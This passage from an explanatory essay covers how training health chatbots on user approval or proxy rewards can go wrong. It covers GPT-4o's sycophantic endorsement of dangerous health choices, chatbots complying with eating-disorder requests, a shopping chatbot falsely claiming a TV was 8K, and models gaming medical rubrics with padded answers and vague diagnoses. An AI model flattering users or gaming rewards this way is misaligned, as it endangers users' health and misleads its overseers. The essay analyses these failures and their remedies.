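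Users chose to publish these two replies, so they don't show how often the model endorsed dangerous health decisions. The previous version might have given some of the same answers. But in both replies the model praised people for something that could have seriously harmed them, and a person who felt good about the decision might well have clicked thumbs-up.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. Managers released the update because of the positive user response, a decision the company later called wrong. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible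 for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back.

User approval was both part of the training reward and a reason to release the model. A test based on approval can't show where approval is misleading. The expert testers noticed a problem because they were judging something other than user approval, even though they couldn't quantify it.

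By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even if user tests looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with advice that is harming them.

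This is the best evidence that training on approval has affected a widely used product, but it isn't a clean experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company has not published a comparison of the model with and without the new reward, and it described the ratings as "likely amplifying" the shift. Some signs of trouble also came before the April update, so the new reward can't explain them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a wave of puzzling emails that company leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

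### What chatbots tell teenagers to eat

*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, March 2026) shows how far chatbots' diet plans can differ from professional ones. The researchers tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Chat and Perplexity on four invented 15-year-olds: a boy and a girl who were overweight, and a boy and a girl with obesity. Each chatbot wrote a three-day plan for each teenager, for a total of 60 daily menus.

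The researchers wrote the prompts in simple Turkish and did not specify a calorie target. In one, a boy who is 170 cm tall and weighs 89 kg asks for a three-day weight-loss plan with three meals and two snacks a day. He wants portions in grams or milliliters and foods that are easy to find in Turkey. For comparison, a dietitian who specializes in children and adolescents wrote a one-day plan for each teenager.

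The chatbots' menus averaged 695 kcal a day less than the dietitian's. The first row below shows rough daily averages inferred from the researchers' statistical analysis.

| | Dietitian | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per day | About 2,200 kcal | About 1,500 kcal |
| Energy from carbohydrate | 44–46% | 32–36% |
| Energy from protein | 18–20% | 22–24% |
| Energy from fat | 36–37% | 42–45% |

The gap varied widely, with the study's 95% range running from 82 kcal more than the dietitian's plan to 1,473 kcal less. Using the earlier figure of 7,700 kcal per kilogram of fat, eating 695 kcal less a day would lead to about 0.6 kg of extra fat loss a week. A growing teenager who followed the average menu for months could miss out on energy and nutrients they need, even though it was far from a crash diet.

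Part of the gap arises because the prompt asked for weight loss, while the dietitian followed guidelines that advise overweight teenagers to keep their weight steady or gain more slowly. The dietitian therefore didn't cut calories for the two overweight teenagers, and cut about 500 kcal a day for the two with obesity. If a chatbot gave an overweight girl an ordinary weight-loss plan, the plan would look several hundred calories too low even if the arithmetic was correct. The chatbot would still have failed to tell her that she might not need to lose weight.

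The comparison also relies on one dietitian and four invented teenagers. In Burton's *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, public health researcher Rebecca Raeside points out that no teenager wrote the prompts. The young people she works with often check a chatbot's answer against other sources, so they may not follow a bad plan exactly. Bilen agrees that researchers need to study how people use these plans.

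Other studies are more favorable to chatbots. Bilen and colleagues cite a review in which most studies found ChatGPT's meal plans satisfactory overall, and sometimes as good as or better than dietitians' plans. They also cite a comparison of three chatbots' weight-loss plans for adults, with targets of 1,400 to 1,800 kcal. The diets were generally of acceptable quality but missed some of the calorie targets.

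### Advice for people with eating disorders

A weight-loss plan that is reasonable for most adults can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, NPR, December 6, 2026) reported that chatbots' advice could make eating disorders worse. Many young people who look for diet advice may already be at risk. In a survey of 315 Bulgarian high school students cited by Bilen and colleagues, about 31% used the internet, including ChatGPT, for information on healthy eating. About a quarter wanted to be thinner, and 10.5% reported unhealthy ways of controlling their weight, such as vomiting after meals or taking laxatives.

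The Brief's *Why chatbots give dangerous advice to people with eating disorders* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 study in which clinical experts helped identify wording that leads models to give harmful answers. The researchers then made progressively more dangerous requests, and the models tended to comply when they should have refused or challenged them. Gallagher's *AI and Teen Diet Risks* (2025) describes work in which Stanford University and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, identified six risks for people susceptible to eating disorders.

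A chatbot built for this group has also given harmful advice. The US National Eating Disorders Association disabled its chatbot, Tessa, on May 30, 2023, after it gave users diet tips, according to Michigan Public (2023). Weight-loss advice can fuel an eating disorder, even though it may sound harmless to most people.

### Did approval training cause the bad diet advice?

A chatbot could write the same diet plans even if no user had ever rated its answers. Low-carbohydrate diets are popular online, and a language model that learned from online text may reproduce them. Bilen and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of the plans' low carbohydrate content. They also suggest that chatbots adapt their answers to satisfy users, but they tested neither explanation.

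Poor arithmetic is another possible explanation. One study found that ChatGPT's calorie errors were much smaller when the prompt included a target, though in another it still made mistakes when given one. Such errors are a problem for anyone who follows the plan, but they aren't evidence that the chatbot has learned what pleases people.

The eating-disorder studies are somewhat more suggestive, because training on approval would be expected to encourage a model to go along with dangerous requests. But developers also train chatbots to follow instructions, and a model that follows them too literally would behave in much the same way. To separate these causes, researchers would need to ask a model the same diet questions before and after it was trained on user approval. Williams and Carroll could draw a causal conclusion because they made this kind of comparison in their simulations, whereas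 the diet studies tested only finished products.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a deployed health recommender that drifted toward harmful advice because its operator trained it on users' reported results. The Tokyo weight-loss app's suggestions became monotonous but not dangerous. GPT-4o is a closer case, although it was a general chatbot whose users rated its answers rather than their later health.

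The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Companies seldom publish the rewards they use in training or let outsiders examine old versions of their systems, so a gradual change toward harmful advice could easily escape notice. An operator could check for such a change by saving each version, asking all of them the same health questions, and having clinicians compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The questions would need to include messages from people who seem desperate to lose weight, since a system that had learned to target them might answer everyone else well.

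## Would waiting for later outcomes solve the problem?

Waiting would correct mistakes that come from a short horizon. In the two-plan example, an operator who waited two years instead of eight weeks would stop promoting the severe plan. But few operators can wait that long, so researchers have developed substitutes. Some simulate the consequences of advice, some predict them from early measurements, and some subtract an estimate of later harm from the reward. These methods have had some success with shopping advice, job training and toothbrushing reminders. They work best when someone already knows roughly what the later harm will be, but nobody knew that about liquid protein until people had died.

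### Rating advice after seeing simulated consequences

A person who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects the guess. If a chatbot tells a shopper that a cheap television has every feature they want, the shopper expects to be happy with it and gives a high rating. Training on these ratings rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a remedy called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which the rater sees a plausible outcome first. It has four steps:

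1. The chatbot advises a customer, played by another language model.
2. The customer buys a product or leaves without one.
3. A simulator, also a language model, reveals the result, such as whether the television has the required resolution.
4. The customer says which of two such experiences was better, and the developer trains the chatbot on these choices.

In the main experiments, each customer needed a particular feature and chose among three products whose full details only the chatbot could see. The researchers scored the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, the score was

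cheapest suitable price / price paid.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen, and the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77. In one conversation, the customer bought a $1,010 television after a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that it was also 8K, although the listing didn't specify the resolution.

The researchers also recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, assigned at random. Participants rated the chatbot after choosing a product and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. Those who had bought something could keep or return it.

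| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated customers** | | |
| Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| True utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| **Human participants** | | |
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

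An operator comparing the two chatbots by people's first ratings would have found them about equal. For restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training with hindsight improved true utility.

None of these tasks was medical, and the human participants didn't spend their own money or live with their choices. A product listing can show whether a television has an 8K screen, but not how a diet will affect someone's health in five years.

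Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator can still help because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misdescribing a product. When they replaced the simulator with a much smaller model, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but stayed positive.

This argument covers how the chatbot describes an option, but the chatbot also influences which option people choose. Training will favor any option whose results the simulator overestimates. Suppose a simulator trained on enthusiastic dieters' posts predicts that 40% of people on the severe plan will keep the weight off for two years, when only 10% will. If it correctly predicts 20% for the gradual plan, the chatbot will learn to recommend the severe plan without lying about it. A simulator built in 1976 would have had no reports of liquid-protein deaths to learn from.

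The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings come closer to reflecting a person's whole future as the simulated period grows. The speed depends on γ, the weight given to a result relative to the same result one step earlier. If each step is a month, the share of the total weight that falls after the first *n* months is γ^*n*. With γ = 0.99, a two-month simulation leaves out 98% of the weight, a two-year simulation 79% and a ten-year simulation 30%.

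People can also see how a choice turned out without learning that a better one was available. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only model with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer got the required feature and had no reason to complain. Similarly, someone who does well on a severe diet doesn't find out whether an easier one would have worked.

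### Predicting late outcomes from early measurements

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, predict late outcomes from past records instead of a simulator. Their method needs an experiment that includes several early measurements but ends before the late outcome. It also needs other records that contain the same early measurements and the late outcome, though these don't have to show which treatment people received. The calculation has three steps:

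1. Use the other records to work out how the early measurements predict the late outcome.
2. Apply that formula to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index between the treated and untreated groups.

Athey and colleagues tested this on a California job-training program with nine years of data. They learned a prediction formula from three other locations, then applied it to only the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records from Riverside. The resulting estimate came close to the program's actual long-term effect there. For average employment, it was also more precise than an estimate based on the full nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller, because it left out chance events in the later years.

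The method can also improve decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a study of customer revenue, found that surrogate-index estimates made after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Targeting customers to maximize revenue in the first one to six months didn't detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

The key assumption is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. This is Prentice's criterion for drug markers, applied to several measurements together. In the simplest case, the true long-term effect is

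sum of (effect on each early measurement × its predictive weight) + direct effect.

The surrogate index estimates the sum on the assumption that the direct effect is zero. Suppose a trial compares a severe diet with a gradual one and measures weight and blood pressure at three months. In past records, each kilogram lost predicts a ten-year risk of serious illness 0.4 percentage points lower, and each 1 mm Hg drop in blood pressure predicts a further 0.2 points. People on the severe diet lose 5 kg more and have a 5 mm Hg larger drop in blood pressure. The index therefore predicts that their ten-year risk will be 3 points lower than that of people on the gradual diet.

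Now suppose the severe diet also damages the heart without changing weight or blood pressure, and this damage adds 4 points to the risk. Overall, the diet then raises the risk by 1 point, so the index favors the wrong diet. This is another case of the surrogate paradox. Enrolling more people would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong.

Adding more early measurements can reduce this error. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index based only on clicks would predict too many sales, but one that also included time spent on the seller's website would probably do better. In a diet trial, ultrasound scans could detect gallstones before they caused symptoms. But researchers have to suspect a harm before they think to measure it. Adding standard laboratory tests to an index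 would have done little to reveal the danger of liquid protein.

The data used to build the index can't reveal the missing harm either, because the experimental data don't include the late outcome and the other records don't show who received the treatment. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have correctly predicted long-term results in several earlier studies. That could work well for a standard weight-loss program, but it would be riskier for a diet a chatbot has just invented, which might cause harm in a way that none of the earlier programs did.

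The prediction can fail in two other ways. The link between early and late results must be the same in the experiment as in the other records, so a formula based on 60-year-olds with diabetes may not suit healthy 25-year-olds. Hidden differences between people can also distort the formula. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such differences leads to overestimates of long-term effects. For example, highly motivated people may lose more weight at first and also take better care of themselves for years afterward. The formula would then overstate the long-term benefit of early weight loss, because some of the benefit seen in past records came from motivation.

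### How often do early results reverse?

Technology companies have more experience with this problem than health apps do, because they run thousands of short experiments a year and care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely help in the short term and hurt in the long term, or the reverse. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

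Many of the exceptions involve material that is appealing at first but poor in quality. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off parts of its ranking system that demoted clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

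A crash diet resembles clickbait in this respect, so the low overall rate of reversals is only partly reassuring. The platforms also measured activity or revenue, and a person can stay active on an app that is bad for their health. Two months is short even for studying weight regain.

Records of long experiments may also make reversals look rarer or more common than they are. Companies usually end an experiment early if its first results are very good or very bad, and published examples tend to be the surprising ones. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace well-run long-term experiments. They add that even a few are valuable, because a company can use them to check its short-term predictions.

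### Delayed costs in a toothbrushing app

When designers expect a particular later harm, they can subtract its estimated cost from the reward immediately. Oralytics, an app that encourages toothbrushing, uses an algorithm to decide twice a day whether to send a prompt. One prompt may help, but too many may annoy people and lead them to ignore later ones. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, therefore defined

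reward = brushing quality − cost of the prompt.

Brushing quality is the time spent brushing minus the time spent pressing too hard, in seconds. The researchers capped it at 180 so that the algorithm wouldn't gain from overbrushing. Sending no prompt costs nothing. The cost of sending one depends on roughly the past week:

- It costs 100 points if the person has been brushing well, at more than 111 seconds on average, and has received prompts more than half the time.
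- It costs 100 points if the person has received prompts more than 80% of the time, however well they brush.

If both conditions apply, the prompt lowers the reward by 200 points. For someone who has averaged 120 seconds and received prompts 60% of the time, brushing well for 120 seconds gives a reward of 20 after another prompt and 120 without one. The algorithm will learn not to prompt this person, even if a prompt would have added a few seconds.

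In the researchers' simulations, a reward with no penalty for prompts led to the worst brushing in every scenario. However, this test favored their design because the simulated users grew tired of prompts at the same thresholds the researchers had used to set the penalty.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 people each used the app for 70 days. The algorithm learned that prompts helped in the evening if a person had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also seemed to learn that prompts helped some poor brushers in the morning. To check these patterns, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times, assuming that prompts had no benefit in the situation they were testing. The simulations often produced something very similar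 to the morning pattern, so it was probably due to chance. An operator could use the same check before trusting a pattern in diet data.

The penalty in the Oralytics reward covers annoyance over days or weeks, while dental disease can take years to develop. The designers could include annoyance because they expected it and could count the prompts, but they couldn't have included a penalty for a harm nobody had thought of.

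Forman and colleagues have applied similar learning algorithms to weight-loss treatment. Their 2023 trial protocol, which Trella and colleagues cite, covers whether the approach works and is worth the cost. An algorithm that shifts coaches' time toward people who need it could save money without making anyone's diet more extreme. But if the algorithm uses weight during treatment to measure how well coaching works, it doesn't account for any weight people regain afterward.

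### Problems with real follow-up

Training on real later outcomes can work when those outcomes are public. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events and scored each forecast against what happened. This reduced a standard measure of forecasting error by 27%. The events took from days to several weeks to resolve, and the model's forecasts had no effect on them. Nobody had to report back, because the results were public.

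Health advice lacks these advantages. A forecast is right or wrong, but judging advice requires knowing what would have happened without it. Users can also leave. If an app loses 5% of its remaining users each month, it will have 29% of its original users after two years and about 5% after five. The people who stay may be the ones doing well.

An operator must also keep making recommendations while it waits. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) considers an online shop that wants to recommend ebooks customers will finish within 90 days. New books arrive every day, so waiting 90 days to learn about each one would hurt the shop's recommendations. The paper suggests using an early proxy, such as how far the customer has read after one day.

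Let *D* be the number of predictions the shop makes before a result arrives, and *N* the number of books. Mann and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the total loss from the shop's mistakes grows with *D* × *N* if it ignores the proxy and with *D* + *N* if it uses it. With *D* = 1,000 and *N* = 100, these terms are 100,000 and 1,100, leaving aside the other terms in the formulas. But the proof assumes that the proxy captures everything about a book that affects whether people finish it. In their simulations, relying on a useless proxy was usually worse than ignoring it.

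Old results can still be useful after an operator replaces its model. For example, five-year results for a 500 kcal liquid diet are useful even if the chatbot that recommended it is no longer in use, as long as someone recorded the recommendation. Predictions based on old results go out of date more easily. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described how a team might find that activity at seven days predicts activity at 60 days, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity at seven days would rise, but it would no longer predict later activity in the same way. An app judged by weight at three months could do something similar by making the diet very strict in the last week before the weigh-in.

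Rare harms require a very large number of people. If a harm affects a fraction *p* of users, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* users is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To have a 95% chance of recording at least one death, an app must follow about 3/*p* users, where *p* is the chance that the diet kills a given user. If liquid protein killed one user in 17,000, that would be about 51,000 users. The app would need many more to tell that the diet was responsible.

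Even with complete records, an operator would struggle to work out which advice caused a result. Over two years, a user may get hundreds of suggestions from a chatbot, start a new drug and change jobs. If they then develop gallstones, the operator can't tell from that one case which suggestion contributed, if any did. The operator could measure the effect of one piece of advice by assigning it at random and comparing the groups later, but can't run a separate two-year experiment for every suggestion. Sigerson and colleagues also note that many long experiments test a product that keeps changing.

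### A chatbot mode for long-term well-being

Despite the difficulties, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that chatbot providers offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. It would be for personal matters such as relationships, habits and difficult decisions. The ordinary mode would remain for tasks like coding and summarizing, where users can judge the result immediately.

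Users would choose whether they wanted the chatbot to carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them as a coach would. Providers would contact people who had agreed to it days or weeks later and ask about things like regret and progress toward their goals. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Score individual replies for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as supporting someone without endorsing everything they say.
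- Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out.
- Compare whole conversations and favor those that left people with less regret or more clarity.

Only the third directly uses what people report later. The first two are easier to use because they rely on predictions, but those predictions need checking against real outcomes. Even a follow-up after a few weeks would be too soon for many diets, including the severe plan in the two-plan example. Anderson and colleagues allow for longer follow-up, but every extra month makes the data slower to collect and less complete.

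They acknowledge that follow-up can be biased and threaten privacy, and they want providers to collect as little data as possible. Collecting less data protects privacy but makes later outcomes harder to track. OpenAI's exclusion of connected health records from training involves a similar trade-off.

The proposal could also be paternalistic. A company that trains a chatbot for well-being has to decide what well-being means, and the chatbot may then push users toward the company's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that people would choose the mode themselves, see a brief reason whenever the chatbot disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because default settings and the names of the modes can still steer people, and they want independent checks on those choices too.

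This is a good answer for the man with the wedding. A coaching chatbot could tell him that some of the lost weight would be water and that he might regain much of the rest by spring. He could reasonably decide to lose the weight anyway. The answer is weaker for someone with an eating disorder, who might overrule the chatbot because of the illness.

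## How can expert knowledge and limits be combined with outcome data?

Specialists already know some things that a recommender would otherwise learn by harming people, such as that eating 300 kcal a day can kill. An operator can use that knowledge as a starting belief that data can change, as a penalty for straying from what experts would recommend, or as a limit that no score can override. Each tool has a different weakness, so a careful design would use all three. Experts also make mistakes, as they did about the heart drugs in CAST, so the design needs a way to correct their judgments when good data contradicts them.

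### An expert prior that reports can't swamp

An expert prior is what specialists believe about a piece of advice before the new outcome data arrive. Suppose they expect a severe diet to change people's health by −1 on some scale, where negative numbers mean harm. They aren't certain, so they give this belief a variance of 1, which leaves a 16% chance that the diet helps. Users then report an average change of +3. Bayes' rule combines the two:

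new estimate = prior mean + *w* × (average report − prior mean).

The weight on the reports is

*w* = prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the average report).

If single reports have a variance of 25 and their errors are independent, the average of *n* reports has a variance of 25/*n*, because the errors tend to cancel out. With enough reports, this variance falls almost to zero, *w* approaches 1, and the specialists' belief has almost no effect on the estimate. But selective reporting pushes the whole average in one direction, and collecting more reports doesn't remove that bias, so the formula gives the reports too much weight.

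The solution is to add a second variance that doesn't shrink as *n* grows. If the specialists think bias could easily shift the average report by 2 points either way, that variance is 4. The weight on the average report then becomes 1/(1 + 4 + 25/*n*), which stays below 0.2 however large *n* gets.

| Number of reports | Estimate, ignoring bias | Estimate, allowing for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
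| 25 | +1.0 | −0.33 |
| 100 | +2.2 | −0.24 |
| 2,500 | +2.96 | −0.20 |
| No limit | +3 | −0.2 |

An unlimited number of reports would still raise the chance that the diet helps from 16% to 41%, which could be a good reason to run a trial. If a randomized trial then finds a benefit of +1, with an error variance of 0.25, the estimate rises to about +0.7 and the chance that the diet helps to about 95%. In this example, the trial has 16 times the weight of even an unlimited number of reports.

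Large biased samples can produce badly wrong estimates. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records from 2021. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 37 percentage points on average. The smaller one had a median of 2,700 and was off by 14 points.

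*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) describes a method from medical statistics for estimating how biased a study might be. Assessors imagine an ideal version of each study and list how the real one fell short, for example because people dropped out or knew which treatment they were getting. They also list how even the ideal study would not match the question at hand, such as when it used a different dose. They then mark a plausible range for each bias. The method corrects the study's result using the average of each range, and gives the study less weight when the ranges are wider.

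Turner and colleagues used expert judgment to adjust for bias in eight studies of an antibody treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, only one of which was randomized. The adjustment made the treatment look about 10% more effective but nearly tripled the variance of the estimate. Adjusting for bias therefore doesn't always make a treatment look worse, but it usually makes the estimate less certain.

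The final estimate depends heavily on numbers that someone has to choose. If the specialists had given their own belief a variance of 4 instead of 1, the limit on *w* would be 0.5 and the final estimate would be +1. An overconfident panel can set its variance so low that the data barely change the estimate, and an operator that wants to promote a diet can assume that its reports have little bias. Both should commit to their numbers before they see the results. Better still, the operator could phone a random sample of the users who never replied, to measure part of the bias instead of guessing it.

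### A penalty for departing from expert practice

An expert prior can also take the form of a starting policy, meaning how often experts would recommend each plan. The system then earns its reward minus a penalty for moving away from that policy. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The best policy under this rule multiplies each plan's old probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For one plan against the alternatives, that means

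new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap/β).

Suppose dietitians would recommend a severe plan 1% of the time, and user reports give it a reward 3 points higher than the alternatives.

| β | How often the system recommends the severe plan |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% |

A penalty reduces the effect of reward, but a larger reward gap can offset it. At β = 1, a gap of 6 instead of 3 would also bring the plan to 80%, whether the extra reward came from better health or from people who failed and didn't report it. This kind of penalty completely rules out only the plans that experts would never recommend, because a plan that starts with zero odds keeps them whatever its reward.

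What the penalty compares also matters. In *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a program chose insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Its proxy prioritized saving money on insulin, while the true goal was the patients' health. (Pan and colleagues' earlier version of this simulation had cost as the true goal.) The scores below measure health, and higher is better.

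| Training | Health score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for choosing different doses | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for leading to different patient conditions and doses | −47.6 |
| True health goal | −43.4 |

Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes any single decision, but over many doses it pushes a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty on single decisions therefore either allowed the harm or prevented any improvement. A diet chatbot could make the same mistake by lowering its suggested daily intake by 100 kcal every week. Each message would resemble what a dietitian might write, but after ten weeks the user would be eating 1,000 kcal a day less than at the start. The penalty should compare the diet people end up on with the diet experts would have put them on.

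Laidlaw and colleagues' table gives the best penalty strength they found for each method. They found it by measuring the true goal in a simulation, but an operator usually can't measure the true goal. Their theory offers some guidance: the required strength is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between proxy and goal under the starting policy. That factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5.

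Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) take a more cautious approach in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every possible goal that has a given correlation with the proxy and train the program to do well on the least favorable one. In five simulated settings, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. If the starting policy never leads to some situation, there are no data on how bad it might be, so the worst case there has no lower limit. A system built this way would therefore avoid a diet that a chatbot had just invented, however promising it looked.

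A system that stays close to experts' decisions preserves their mistakes along with their knowledge. If every expert avoids a beneficial treatment, the system will hardly ever try it.

### Average limits and limits for every user

A constraint is a limit that advice must meet, however high its reward score. Engineers often write constraints as averages, such as "no more than 1% of users may come to serious harm." Suppose an app recommends a severe plan to 10,000 people. For 9,500 of them, the risk of serious harm is 0.2%, or 19 cases. The other 500 have a history of eating disorders or take drugs that make the plan dangerous, and their risk is 15%, or 75 cases. The total is 94 cases, or 0.94%, so the plan passes even though it seriously harms about one in seven of the people at high risk.

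If harsher advice earns more reward, a system under an average limit will give more of it until it has used up the remaining 0.06 percentage points. It may direct this advice at people who rate harmful advice highly, as the simulated chatbots did when they singled out vulnerable users.

A rule applied to each user would instead forbid any plan whose estimated risk for that user exceeds 1%. The 500 people at high risk would get a different plan, and the 19 other cases would remain. This rule protects small high-risk groups better, but the app has to identify who is in them. If someone, like the man with the wedding, doesn't mention their medication, the app should ask about it. If they don't answer, it should treat them as someone for whom the strict plan could be dangerous.

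Some rules don't require a risk estimate. A rule such as "no plan below 800 kcal a day without a doctor" would have blocked the liquid-protein diets before anyone understood how they killed people. Simple rules like this are easy to check but also easy to get around. A chatbot that isn't allowed to recommend less than 1,200 kcal a day could recommend exactly 1,200 kcal and two hours of running a day. Laidlaw and colleagues note that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a good reward to designing good constraints.

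Rules also block some good advice. Supervised rapid diets help some people lose more weight than gradual ones do, so a strict calorie minimum needs an exception for people under medical care.

### Rubrics and vetoes in medical AI

Developers already use doctors' judgment to score health chatbots, mostly through rubrics, which list what a good answer should or shouldn't contain and assign points to each item. Physicians wrote a rubric for each of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health answers. A language model checks an answer against the rubric and adds up the points. Developers can use the total as a test score or as a reward in training.

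Adding up points can hide a fatal mistake. Suppose telling someone to call an ambulance is worth 5 points and ten minor tips are worth 1 point each. An answer that says to call an ambulance and gives three tips scores 8, while an answer that gives all ten tips but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 10.

In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to question and diagnose simulated patients, using a veto to keep high scores on other qualities from making up for an unsafe answer. Each turn of the conversation is scored on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy and empathy. If the safety score is below a threshold, the reward is −1, whatever the other scores are. If safety passes but reasoning or medical accuracy fails, the reward is −0.75. Only an answer that passes all three checks gets a weighted sum of its scores. Without the veto, an answer with a safety score of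 0 and perfect scores on everything else would earn 0.875, if all eight qualities counted equally on a scale from 0 to 1. But the veto relies on another model to score safety, so it can't catch dangers that model doesn't detect.

Models can also learn to exploit rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical rubrics and had three leading AI models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

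Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' content is partly to blame. About 90% of the points were for including something in the answer, and only about 9% were for avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead someone.

The quality of the grader matters too. When a weaker model checked answers against the rubric during medical training, the share of newly awarded points that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. That share stayed between 15% and 21% with a better grader.

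*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to summing the criteria into a score. Training a small model on summed medical criteria raised its HealthBench rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in text.

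The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without changing their wording, so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. This raised the physician-criteria score back to 34.9. Their full method, which also rewrote each group and added a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. Shorter answers barely helped, and a penalty for departing from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. The grouping result shows that summing points caused part of the damage, but even the full method left the model well below where it had started. An AI model, not a doctor, judged whether answers met the physicians' criteria.

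Rewarding precision and penalizing specific tricks look more promising. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a model rewarded only for covering a medical rubric won 10.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric, while a model also rewarded for precision won 68.0%. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that a model in training added rare diseases to every list of possible diagnoses and used vague terms that matched many diseases. They penalized both tricks, but developers can only penalize tricks that someone has noticed.

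A rubric is also a proxy, for expert judgment. An operator can check it by asking clinicians to compare old and new answers without the rubric. Even a perfect rubric would only make the system agree with its experts, including when they are wrong.

### How experts got peanuts wrong

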